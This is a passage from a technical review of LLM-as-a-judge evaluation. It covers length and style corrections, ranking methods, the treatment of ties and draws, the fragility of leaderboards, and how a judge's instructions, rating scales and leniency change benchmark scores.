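Outright cycles between systems were rare. Xu and colleagues found none when they averaged the four judge calls for each pair and instruction. When they instead picked one of the four calls at random, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

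Inconsistency is more common on single instructions, but the rate depends on another analysis choice, how ties are defined. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of instructions for three closely matched models, compared with 4.0% for three models far apart. Those figures treat any preference probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they count it as a violation if A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. That pattern is weak evidence of inconsistent judging, because two gaps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, the rates fall to 2.9% and 0.25%.

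Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These measures are strict, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved. The high tau values for most of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' baselines suggest that many of the moves are swaps of this kind. Such a swap can still change the result of a paper that reports a model in "third place".

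They propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry model produces the ranking. This raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.632 to 0.684 without a length correction, and from 0.821 to 0.863 with one. The tournament requires 190 pairings, while a fixed baseline requires 19. At four calls per instruction, that is about 612,000 judge calls compared with 61,000, and each added model has to be compared with every model already ranked.

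Xu and colleagues also propose SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. SWIM first compares a new model with a randomly chosen opponent and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to estimate its provisional strength. It then compares the new model with the one closest to it in strength and runs the fit again. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the leaderboard's size, so a model added to a list of 20 faces about five. SWIM agreed with human rankings almost as well as the full tournament did.

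### Adjusting for length and formatting

In those results, the length correction raised the correlation with human votes by far more than the tournament did. In the regression behind that correction, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers candidate m to baseline b on instruction x as

logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Here θ is a system's general strength, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens, so extra length matters less once one answer is much longer than the other. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the candidate's results. The last term accounts for instructions that are easier or harder for the baseline. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities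 over all instructions. This average estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long.

The correction changes scores considerably. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for concise answers, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when it was asked for detailed answers, the rate was 64.3%. The correction changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

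Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate because most of the answers were now useless. The basic regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

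LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for Chatbot Arena's human votes. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of A beating B becomes

logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

where β is a system's strength and z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values before normalisation, which makes 20 against 40 tokens a large gap and 500 against 520 a small one. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, while none of the formatting coefficients exceeded 0.031.

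With all four features in the model, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus's rank also depended on which features were included. It was 16th with none, 14th with length alone, 8th with formatting alone and 10th with both. A researcher who "controls for style" still has to decide what counts as style, and could defend any of these ranks.

Li and colleagues applied the same regression to Arena-Hard's judge verdicts and tested it by telling models to change their style. An instruction to give as much detail as possible raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5 under the ordinary scoring. With style control, the model scored 39.8 with the instruction and 41.7 without it, so the advantage disappeared. An instruction to use as much formatting as possible barely changed the ordinary score, but under style control it put the model almost seven points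 behind the version without the instruction. Either the regression subtracted too much or the instruction made the answers worse, and the scores alone don't show which. Style control also raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model with short answers, from 23.1 to 33.2.

AlpacaEval fits the length coefficient separately for each candidate and keeps the instruction difficulties fixed, so adding a system does not change the other systems' scores. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena fit one set of style coefficients for all systems together, so a candidate's adjusted score depends partly on which other systems are in the pool, which affects comparisons of leaderboards over time.

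The best evidence that such corrections improve a benchmark comes from AlpacaEval, whose rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 before LMSYS had adjusted its own ranking for style, although the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Later comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear because the human rankings they used were also style-controlled. In one, Arena-Hard's Kendall correlation with human votes rose from 0.853 to 0.937 under style control. Xu and colleagues also used a style-controlled human ranking. Removing the same influence from both rankings should bring them closer whether or not that influence was a fault.

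Length adjustment removes a bias if judges simply like longer answers. But a worked solution to a reasoning problem is both longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, and a regression on stored verdicts cannot separate the effect of length from that of correctness. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would be a better test. Until someone runs them, the adjusted score shows only how models would compare if their answers were equally long, while the raw score compares the answers users would actually get.

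### Win rate, Elo and Bradley-Terry

When all systems are compared with a single baseline, the basic Bradley-Terry model ranks them exactly as their win rates do, as the previous section showed. The two rankings can differ when systems face different opponents, because a 60% win rate against strong systems indicates a better system than 60% against weak ones. Elo, the rating system from chess, also accounts for the opponent's strength, but it processes comparisons one at a time. Each comparison changes a system's rating by k(S − p), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, p is the score predicted from the current ratings, and k sets the size of the step. The final Elo ratings therefore depend on k and on the order of the comparisons. Bradley-Terry ratings depend on neither, because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once.

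*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) applied several ranking methods to the same human votes in each of two datasets. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 57 models and about 245,000 comparisons, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM dataset had 11 models with about 500 comparisons each. The table shows the rank correlations between methods.

| | SLAM (even match-ups) | Chatbot Arena (uneven match-ups) |
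|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry and win rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Bradley-Terry and Elo | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Elo and win rate | 0.91 | 0.93 |

As expected, Bradley-Terry and win rate nearly agree when the match-ups are even and differ more when they are not. Elo differs from win rate even on the balanced data, where there is little unevenness to correct. This is probably because Elo is less stable. Daynauth and colleagues found that its results varied more with its settings than those of the other methods, particularly on the small dataset.

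Studies disagree on which ranking method is best. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Bradley-Terry preserved 77% of the three-model orderings implied by head-to-head majorities, compared with 68% for Elo. Elo was better at predicting held-out results, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.90 against 0.82. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found Elo the worst of four systems at prediction, with a median accuracy 3.6 points below the others. The tests differed in that Tang and colleagues predicted each vote from the votes before it and included draws as a possible outcome. A researcher could cite whichever study supports their preferred method. The better argument for Bradley-Terry is that it leaves researchers fewer settings to choose.

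Smaller variations within Bradley-Terry seem harmless. Xu and colleagues fitted their tournament data with the judge's probabilities, with plain wins and losses, and with a tie band around 50%. The Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.684, 0.663 and 0.674, respectively. With 20 models, the largest gap is equivalent to ordering two of the 190 model pairs differently.

### What a draw means

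All these methods usually treat a draw as evidence that two systems are equally good. Chatbot Arena's version of Bradley-Terry, for instance, counts a draw as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred system. Tang and colleagues suspected that a draw reveals more about the prompt than about the systems' relative ability. Two systems of very different ability will both succeed if someone asks for the capital of France.

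Tang and colleagues tested this on three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Four rating systems (Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill) processed the votes in order, predicting each outcome before updating the ratings. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, though the systems still had to predict them.

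Ignoring draws improved predictions by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. Elo's accuracy on the search votes, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the gains did not come simply from making fewer updates. Even a modest improvement is surprising, because discarding a third of the data would normally make predictions worse.

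To find out where draws come from, they had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two systems' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps.

Only part of this carries over to judge models. In an arena, people type their own prompts, so a run of easy ones can make one pair of systems look closer than another. In a judge benchmark, every candidate answers the same prompts, so easy prompts pull all the scores towards 50% and should mostly leave the ranking unchanged. Ignoring ties therefore helps less.

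Judge ties also have causes that human draws lack. Under the agreement rule, a tie may reflect only position bias, and in Yorke's experiment shorter instructions more than doubled the tie rate on the same answers, so these ties depend on the protocol as much as on the prompt. Judge ties may well reflect easy prompts too, which is easy to check on a benchmark by counting how many candidates tie with the baseline on each prompt. But the human data do not justify dropping judge ties by default, especially since dropping them inflates small leads.

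### How few comparisons decide first place

Leaving out draws removes a third of the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked system. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems and dropped the votes that contribute most. They then refit the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order had changed. The search can miss a smaller set that would also work, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers in the table.

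| Comparisons | Who judged | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data moves GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to two much lower-ranked models, Vicuna 13B (43rd) and a StripedHyena model (45th).

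These are worst cases, and ordinary noise would almost never produce them. The chance that deleting two votes at random would remove exactly that pair is about one in 1.65 billion. The result does show that the top two models were practically tied, so ranking first meant very little. But real exclusions aren't random. A filter for careless or malicious votes would target just this kind of implausible upset, and two equally reasonable filters could put different models in first place.

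Rankings from judge models were not consistently easier or harder to overturn than rankings from humans. On MT-Bench, the judge model's rankings were easier to overturn than those from human experts. On Chatbot Arena, the rankings from human votes were slightly easier to overturn at most of the cut-offs that Huang and colleagues tried, which ranged from first place to the top 20.

They suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the benchmark's rankings based on language-model verdicts were also much harder to change than any of the arena rankings. MT-Bench has only six models, and rankings were generally harder to change where the gaps between scores were wider. Closely spaced rankings are fragile in other fields too. Removing just 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games was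 enough to change the top team.

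## Experiments that change the judge's instructions in head-to-head comparisons

The reanalyses above reused existing verdicts. Testing new instructions requires new verdicts, some of which would differ even under the old instructions. An experiment on instructions therefore has to keep the answers being compared fixed and measure how much the verdicts change when the instructions stay the same.

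### Eight sets of instructions for the same answers

Yorke's October experiment does both. GPT-4.1 judged the same 500 pairs of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, which combine three two-way choices:

- **Criteria.** The judge gets either Arena-Hard's criteria or accuracy-first criteria, under which a more helpful but less correct answer should lose. The accuracy-first version does not ask the judge to write its own answer.
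- **Output.** The judge either reasons before its verdict or returns the label alone. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, the label-only version also drops the steps in which the judge writes its own answer, compares both answers with it and corrects mistakes.
- **Task description.** The judge gets either no description or a sentence presenting the prompt as a coding-assistance task. That is false of the mathematics prompts, which make up almost half the set.

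Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all on one day with one fixed version of GPT-4.1. In the table, test-retest disagreement is the share of prompts whose outcome (candidate win, tie or baseline win) changes when the same setup runs again.

| Setup | Score change from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Own test-retest disagreement | Excess (points) | Ties |
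|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – | 18.5% |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy-first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy-first, description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
| Label only, description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy-first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
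| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

Only the output format clearly affects the score. Averaged over the four comparisons that vary only the choice being tested, asking for the label alone lowers the score by 3.7 points. Each of the other two choices changes it by about 0.3 points, less than rerunning the same setup does.

### Subtracting test-retest disagreement

The raw change rate overstates the effect of new instructions. Accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, but rerunning the default changed 21.2%. Yorke therefore subtracts the average of the two setups' test-retest disagreement rates from the raw change rate and calls the remainder the excess. The label-only setup changed 41.6% of outcomes relative to the default. Rerunning the default changed 21.2% and rerunning label-only changed 5.6%, which average to 13.4%, so the excess is 41.6 − 13.4 = 28.2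 points.

A little algebra shows what this measures. Suppose that on one prompt the default setup gives outcome k with probability p_k, and the new setup gives it with probability q_k. Two independent runs of the default disagree with probability 1 − Σp_k², two runs of the new setup with probability 1 − Σq_k², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σp_k q_k. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

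excess = ½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

The excess is zero if the two setups have the same probabilities and positive otherwise. It is not the share of prompts on which the judge's underlying verdict changed. If the default setup gives a win half the time and a tie half the time, and the new setup always gives a tie, the excess on that prompt is 25 points. A setup that is only more consistent therefore also shows an excess, which Yorke counts as part of the effect.

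The choice of which disagreement to subtract is an analysis decision. Subtracting only the default setup's disagreement reduces the label-only excess to 20.5 points, while subtracting only the label-only setup's disagreement raises it to 36.0. When only the default's disagreement is subtracted, the accuracy-first excess falls from 6.7 to 5.7 points, and the coding description's excess falls from 3.8 to 2.1, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The coding description's effect came mostly from the mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong. On the coding prompts alone, its excess was 2.2 points and indistinguishable from zero even by the original method.

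### Why most changes cancel out in the score

The change rate counts every prompt whose winner changes, while the score adds up movements in both directions, so opposite movements cancel. One step on the five-label scale changes a single prompt's score by 25 points and the average over 500 prompts by 0.05 points. If all 105 prompts that changed between the first two default runs had moved one step in the same direction, the score would have shifted by more than five points. If each had moved one step in a random direction, the typical shift would have been about half a point. In fact, 56 moved one way and 49 the other, and the score rose by 1.2 points, partly because prompts can also move along the scale without changing their winner.

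Accuracy-first criteria produced similarly balanced changes, but label-only output did not. With label-only output, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. GPT-4.1 mini's lead disappeared. It would only have shrunk if the new ties had replaced both systems' wins in proportion, so the change hurt GPT-4.1 mini more than o3-mini.

Most changes happen on close prompts. Yorke measures closeness by the margin, which is the absolute value of the average verdict across the two answer orders. It runs from 0 for a tie to 2 for a strong win in both orders. The margins come from a third run that is not used to count the changes. If the same run were used for both, a prompt that tied by chance would count as close and would also be likely to change in the next run.

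| Margin under the default setup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes changed by an unchanged rerun | 43.4% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Average excess across the seven other setups (points) | 18.8 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 7.6 | 10.3 |

When a prompt's margin is zero, any change in the margin changes the outcome, but a margin of 2 has to fall all the way to zero first. The second row shows that new instructions also affect prompts the default judge had decided by a full step. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete data kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

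Counting scores of plus or minus 0.5 as ties did not remove these effects. Every excess stayed above zero, even though these scores appeared in 39.0% of the changes and make up only 29.5% of scores overall.

Correcting for style was less informative. With fixed coefficients, the correction subtracts the same amount from both setups' scores because the answers are identical, so it cannot change the difference between them. When Yorke refitted the coefficients for each setup in the earlier May runs, the label-only score was only 0.74 points below the default. But refitting also removes differences in how length and formatting affect each setup's scores, which may be part of the effect under study.

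The experiment covers one benchmark and one pair of closely matched models. Each change also alters several instructions at once, so the label-only result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Without human labels, the experiment cannot establish which setup is more accurate. The accuracy-first judge did prefer the working program in the programming example described earlier, but that example is only one prompt.

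### Changing the wording but not the question

An excess of a few points may not require new criteria. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judge models with pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. Each judge saw every item twice under each wording. Two of the tasks were head-to-head comparisons, one using 250 pairs of search results and the other 130 pairs of MT-Bench answers.

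Bellibatlu and colleagues' measure is Yorke's excess with the sign reversed. Rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points on the search results and 4.5 on the MT-Bench answers, beyond what the judges' disagreement with themselves accounted for. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, they could not establish that either effect exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance.

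Those estimates are close to the 3.8 points for Yorke's coding description and not far below the 6.7 for accuracy-first criteria. The comparison is rough because the JudgeSense judges could not declare ties and included no OpenAI model. Still, Yorke did not test a paraphrase of the default instructions, so some of the accuracy-first effect could come from the change in wording rather than the new priority on correctness.

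Noisy judges make this kind of effect harder to see. If a share ε of verdicts under both wordings became random, every difference p_k − q_k would shrink by a factor of 1 − ε, and the excess by (1 − ε)². With 30% random verdicts, about half the excess would remain. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly. The judge became less reliable on the MT-Bench answers, with its agreement with itself falling from 96.5% to 88.1%, but the measured effect of rewording also fell, from 8.1 points to 1.2.

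A smaller experiment suggests that rewording can change a judge's usual verdict as well as its consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials per question for each of two judges. For several questions, the majority verdict depended on the prompt.

### Removing a bias by producing ties

Researchers often rewrite a judge's instructions to stop it from rewarding appearances. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles, citation markers and quoted evidence to one answer in each pair. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Under the strictest anti-citation instructions, all three declared a tie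 every time, which is correct when the content is the same.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the judges could still detect real differences. In 100 further pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step in its supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete, plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The judges worked under five levels of instruction:

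- **Level 0:** choose the better answer overall.
- **Level 1:** do not prefer an answer merely because it looks well sourced.
- **Level 2:** ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
- **Level 3:** judge correctness first, then use completeness of support or specificity of reasoning as a tiebreaker.
- **Level 4:** declare a tie if both final answers are correct, even if their support differs.

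The table shows how often each judge declared a tie.

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

The weaker answer almost never won at any level, so nearly every tie replaced a correct verdict. Ties at level 4 are poor evidence of a malfunction, because the instructions require a tie in these cases. Ties at level 3 are more troubling, because several judges declared them even though the instructions required them to use the exact difference that separates the answers.

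A tie reflects good calibration if people also see no difference between the answers; otherwise the judge has lost resolution. Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in only one pair. The three commercial judges declared ties in 93% to 99.5% of these comparisons at levels 2 and 3, which is consistent with the annotators' judgments. On the pairs with a missing step, annotators agreed with few of the ties. At level 3, they had also called a tie on only 12% of the pairs that Claude tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied.

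The loss also varies with the task. In 50 pairs of financial calculations where one answer skipped a step, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time at level 3, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time. When the researchers told Claude to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, it declared a tie on every pair. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the instructions let the judge break ties by quality of reasoning than on how strongly they warn against citations.

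The scoring rule for ties determines whether such a loss shows up in a win rate. Suppose one system always gives the complete answer and another always omits a step. With half credit for ties, Claude's verdicts would give the better system a win rate of 100% at level 0, about 86% at level 3 and 55.5% at level 4. With ties dropped, its win rate would be 100% at every level, and the loss would show only in the falling number of comparisons.

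Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the task into two calls. The first reduces each answer to a standard record of claims, reasoning and missing support, and the second compares the records. The five judges then preferred the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of the HotpotQA comparisons. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call. The first call may do some of the judging, because it lists missing support.

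Order swapping can cause a similar loss through the scoring rule alone. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied the agreement rule, which records a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflict, to 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. Accuracy fell for all five judges, and the drop was statistically significant for three after correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Much of this drop is mechanical, because a judge whose verdicts conflict is right in one of the two orders, but the tie that replaces those verdicts is always wrong on such a benchmark.

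Better instructions can reduce these ties without changing the rule. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged 400 MT-Bench comparisons in both answer orders, a minimal prompt produced ties 32.8% of the time. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, the tie rate fell to 12.5% and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Many of the earlier ties therefore came from inconsistent judging rather than answers of equal quality.

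### Judge models mostly keep their order

The largest comparison of instructions, *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), gives a more reassuring result, though for a different question. It tested 25 open-weight judge models under 15 protocols, including simple prompts, debates between several roles and majority votes. It measured how often each judge agreed with human preferences on 1,030 pairs of answers from four datasets, averaging over both answer orders.

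Judges' accuracy under the simplest protocol had a rank correlation of 0.983 with their average accuracy across all 15 protocols, so a researcher choosing between judge models can usually compare them under one protocol. The correlation is high partly because the judges varied widely, from about 50% to 84.5% accuracy under the simplest protocol, and judges with similar accuracy could still swap ranks. Llama 3 70B ranked third under the simplest protocol, narrowly ahead of two Qwen models, but fell behind both on average and ranked fifth.

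Liu and colleagues ranked the judges rather than the systems being judged, so their result does not contradict Yorke. A judge can be equally accurate under two protocols and still give different verdicts. If it is right on 80% of pairs under each protocol, the two sets of verdicts can differ on up to 40% of pairs. A four-point change also has little effect on a ranking of judges that spans more than 30 points, but it can reverse the order of two nearly equal systems.

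Liu and colleagues also found that longer instructions do not reliably make judges more accurate. Averaged over the 25 models, accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 67.9% across the 15 protocols, and the simple protocol reached 66.2%. Prompts from established benchmarks did no better overall. With GPT-4o as the judge, the simple prompt reached 85.7%, Arena-Hard's 83.0% and AlpacaEval's 81.1%. But on the MT-Bench pairs alone, Arena-Hard's prompt was more accurate, at 83.2% compared with 79.8% for the simple one.

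Yorke's label-only setup removed the judge's reasoning, and the evidence on whether reasoning improves accuracy is similarly mixed. In Liu and colleagues' study, asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered average accuracy from 66.2% to 65.6%, while asking the judge to write its own reference answer raised it to 67.1%. In Soumik's LLMBar test, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged at 83.5%.

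Consistency also depends on the judge and the test. Wang and colleagues found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges did not reason first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared each judge's head-to-head choices with its separate ratings of the same answers. Removing reasoning generally reduced agreement between the two on easier material. On harder material, weaker judges often became less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

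None of this shows whether 53.5 or 49.4 is the better score for GPT-4.1 mini. That would require collecting human preferences on the prompts that the label-only judge turned into ties.

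## Experiments on rating scales, pass-or-fail grading and safety benchmarks

In a head-to-head comparison, instructions that make the judge stricter apply to both answers, so much of their effect cancels out. Ratings and pass-or-fail labels don't have this cancellation. If new instructions lower every rating by half a point, the average also falls by half a point. Two candidates may keep their order, but a published average or harmful-response rate changes with the judge's strictness.

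### Four scales for the same sentences

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured such shifts in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. People recruited online rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Each sentence had 10 raters for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. Ten judge models then rated the same sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100. Each judge received three prompts: a minimal one, a short one with three examples, and a long one that described every point on the scale and gave more examples. The ten judges, four scales and three prompts gave 120 designs per task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all ratings linearly to the range from 1 to 7.

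The mean absolute difference between the judges' average rating and the human average was 0.11 points across all 240 designs. In this figure, ratings that were too high offset ratings that were too low. On individual sentences, the judges were off by an average of 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity). TextBlob, an older rule-based program, had an average sentiment rating only 0.02 points from the human average, closer than the typical judge model's, but it was off by an average of 1.46 points on individual sentences.

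Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this comes from the scale that runs from −3 to 3. Converting its ratings to the scale from 1 to 7 adds four to each, so a judge that gives a harmless sentence a zero, meaning "no toxicity", ends up rating it 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". If this happened on a tenth of the sentences, the average would rise by 0.3 points, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured an average overrating of 0.31 on this scale. Unlike toxicity, sentiment has a neutral midpoint, and for sentiment the scale from −3 to 3 did no worse than the one from 1 to 7.

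Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift in toxicity ratings falls from 0.93 to 0.29 points, and the average shift from 0.19 to 0.07. The long prompt also removed most of the problem, because it explained what each value meant. The 0.93-point shift therefore mainly reflects one badly labelled scale, though a reader who saw only the converted average could not spot the mistake.

Scores on the two finer scales were closer to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 on the two coarser scales. Rounding may explain much of this gain. An average of 10 or 15 human ratings is usually a fraction. If these fractions were evenly spread, a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would be off by a quarter of a point on average, even if it always chose the nearest number. One step on the scale from 0 to 100 equals only 0.06 points on the scale from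 1 to 7.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoided the rounding problem by allowing fractions on every scale. Six judge models and 12 graduate students rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if they order the items differently or if one set is consistently higher. The correlation between the models' average scores and the students' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

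Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best, but the evidence is weak. The average gap between judges and people was 11.1% of the range on the best scale and 12.2% on the worst. The 0–10 scale gave the best agreement on the MT-Bench items. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 to 0.784, which is more than the difference between any two scales in the main result.

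Their comparison of each judge with itself across the three scales is more informative. The average intraclass correlation was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, but 0.740 on MT-Bench's open-ended answers, and only 0.479 for the small model Mistral 7B. Some of this inconsistency would probably appear in a rerun on the same scale, since the judges ran at temperature 1. Even so, converting two studies' scores to a common range does not make them comparable if the task is open-ended.

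The choice of scale and prompt also affects which judge looks best. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, GLM-5.3 agreed best with people under four designs but ranked ninth of ten under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three on the seven-point sentiment scales but eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale. Liu and colleagues' judges kept a much steadier order across protocols, but they differed far more in accuracy. Almost all of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges tracked the human ratings closely, so small changes could reorder them.

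### How accuracy can hold while leniency changes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment used pass-or-fail grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many subjects. The judge was given the question, Gemini's answer and a reference answer, and graded Gemini's answer as correct or incorrect. Ten judge models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort were combined into 60 designs. The designs' accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

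Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives (wrong answers it accepts) rather than false negatives (correct answers it rejects). Accuracy depends on the total number of errors and leniency on how they divide between the two types, so one can stay the same while the other changes a lot. The error counts below are calculated from the published totals and leniency rates.

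| Judge and prompt | Verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b, minimal | 1,200 | 16 | 9 | 97.9% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss 120b, long | 1,200 | 4 | 25 | 97.6% | 13.8% |
| All ten judges, minimal | 12,000 | 330 | 76 | 96.6% | 81.3% |
| All ten judges, long | 12,000 | 249 | 226 | 96.0% | 52.4% |

The long prompt cut leniency by 50 points for gpt-oss 120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but added only four errors in 1,200 verdicts. It cut leniency by 28.9 points across all ten judges.

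The effect on the headline score is much smaller. A benchmark would report the share of answers the judge accepts, which equals the true share of correct answers plus

(wrong answers accepted − correct answers rejected) / all verdicts

With the minimal prompt, the ten judges together overstate Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 2.1 points. With the long prompt, their individual verdicts are less accurate, but they overstate the score by only 0.2 points because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The minimal prompt would still be the better choice for someone who needs each verdict to be right.

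Differences between judge models were larger. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 97.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra 41.1%. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.7 Flash overstates the score by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understates it by 0.8. The 56-point gap in leniency therefore produces a 6.4-point gap in the reported score, which is still enough to reorder systems on a leaderboard where scores are close. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from another Google model, but they could not test this because they had answers from only one system.

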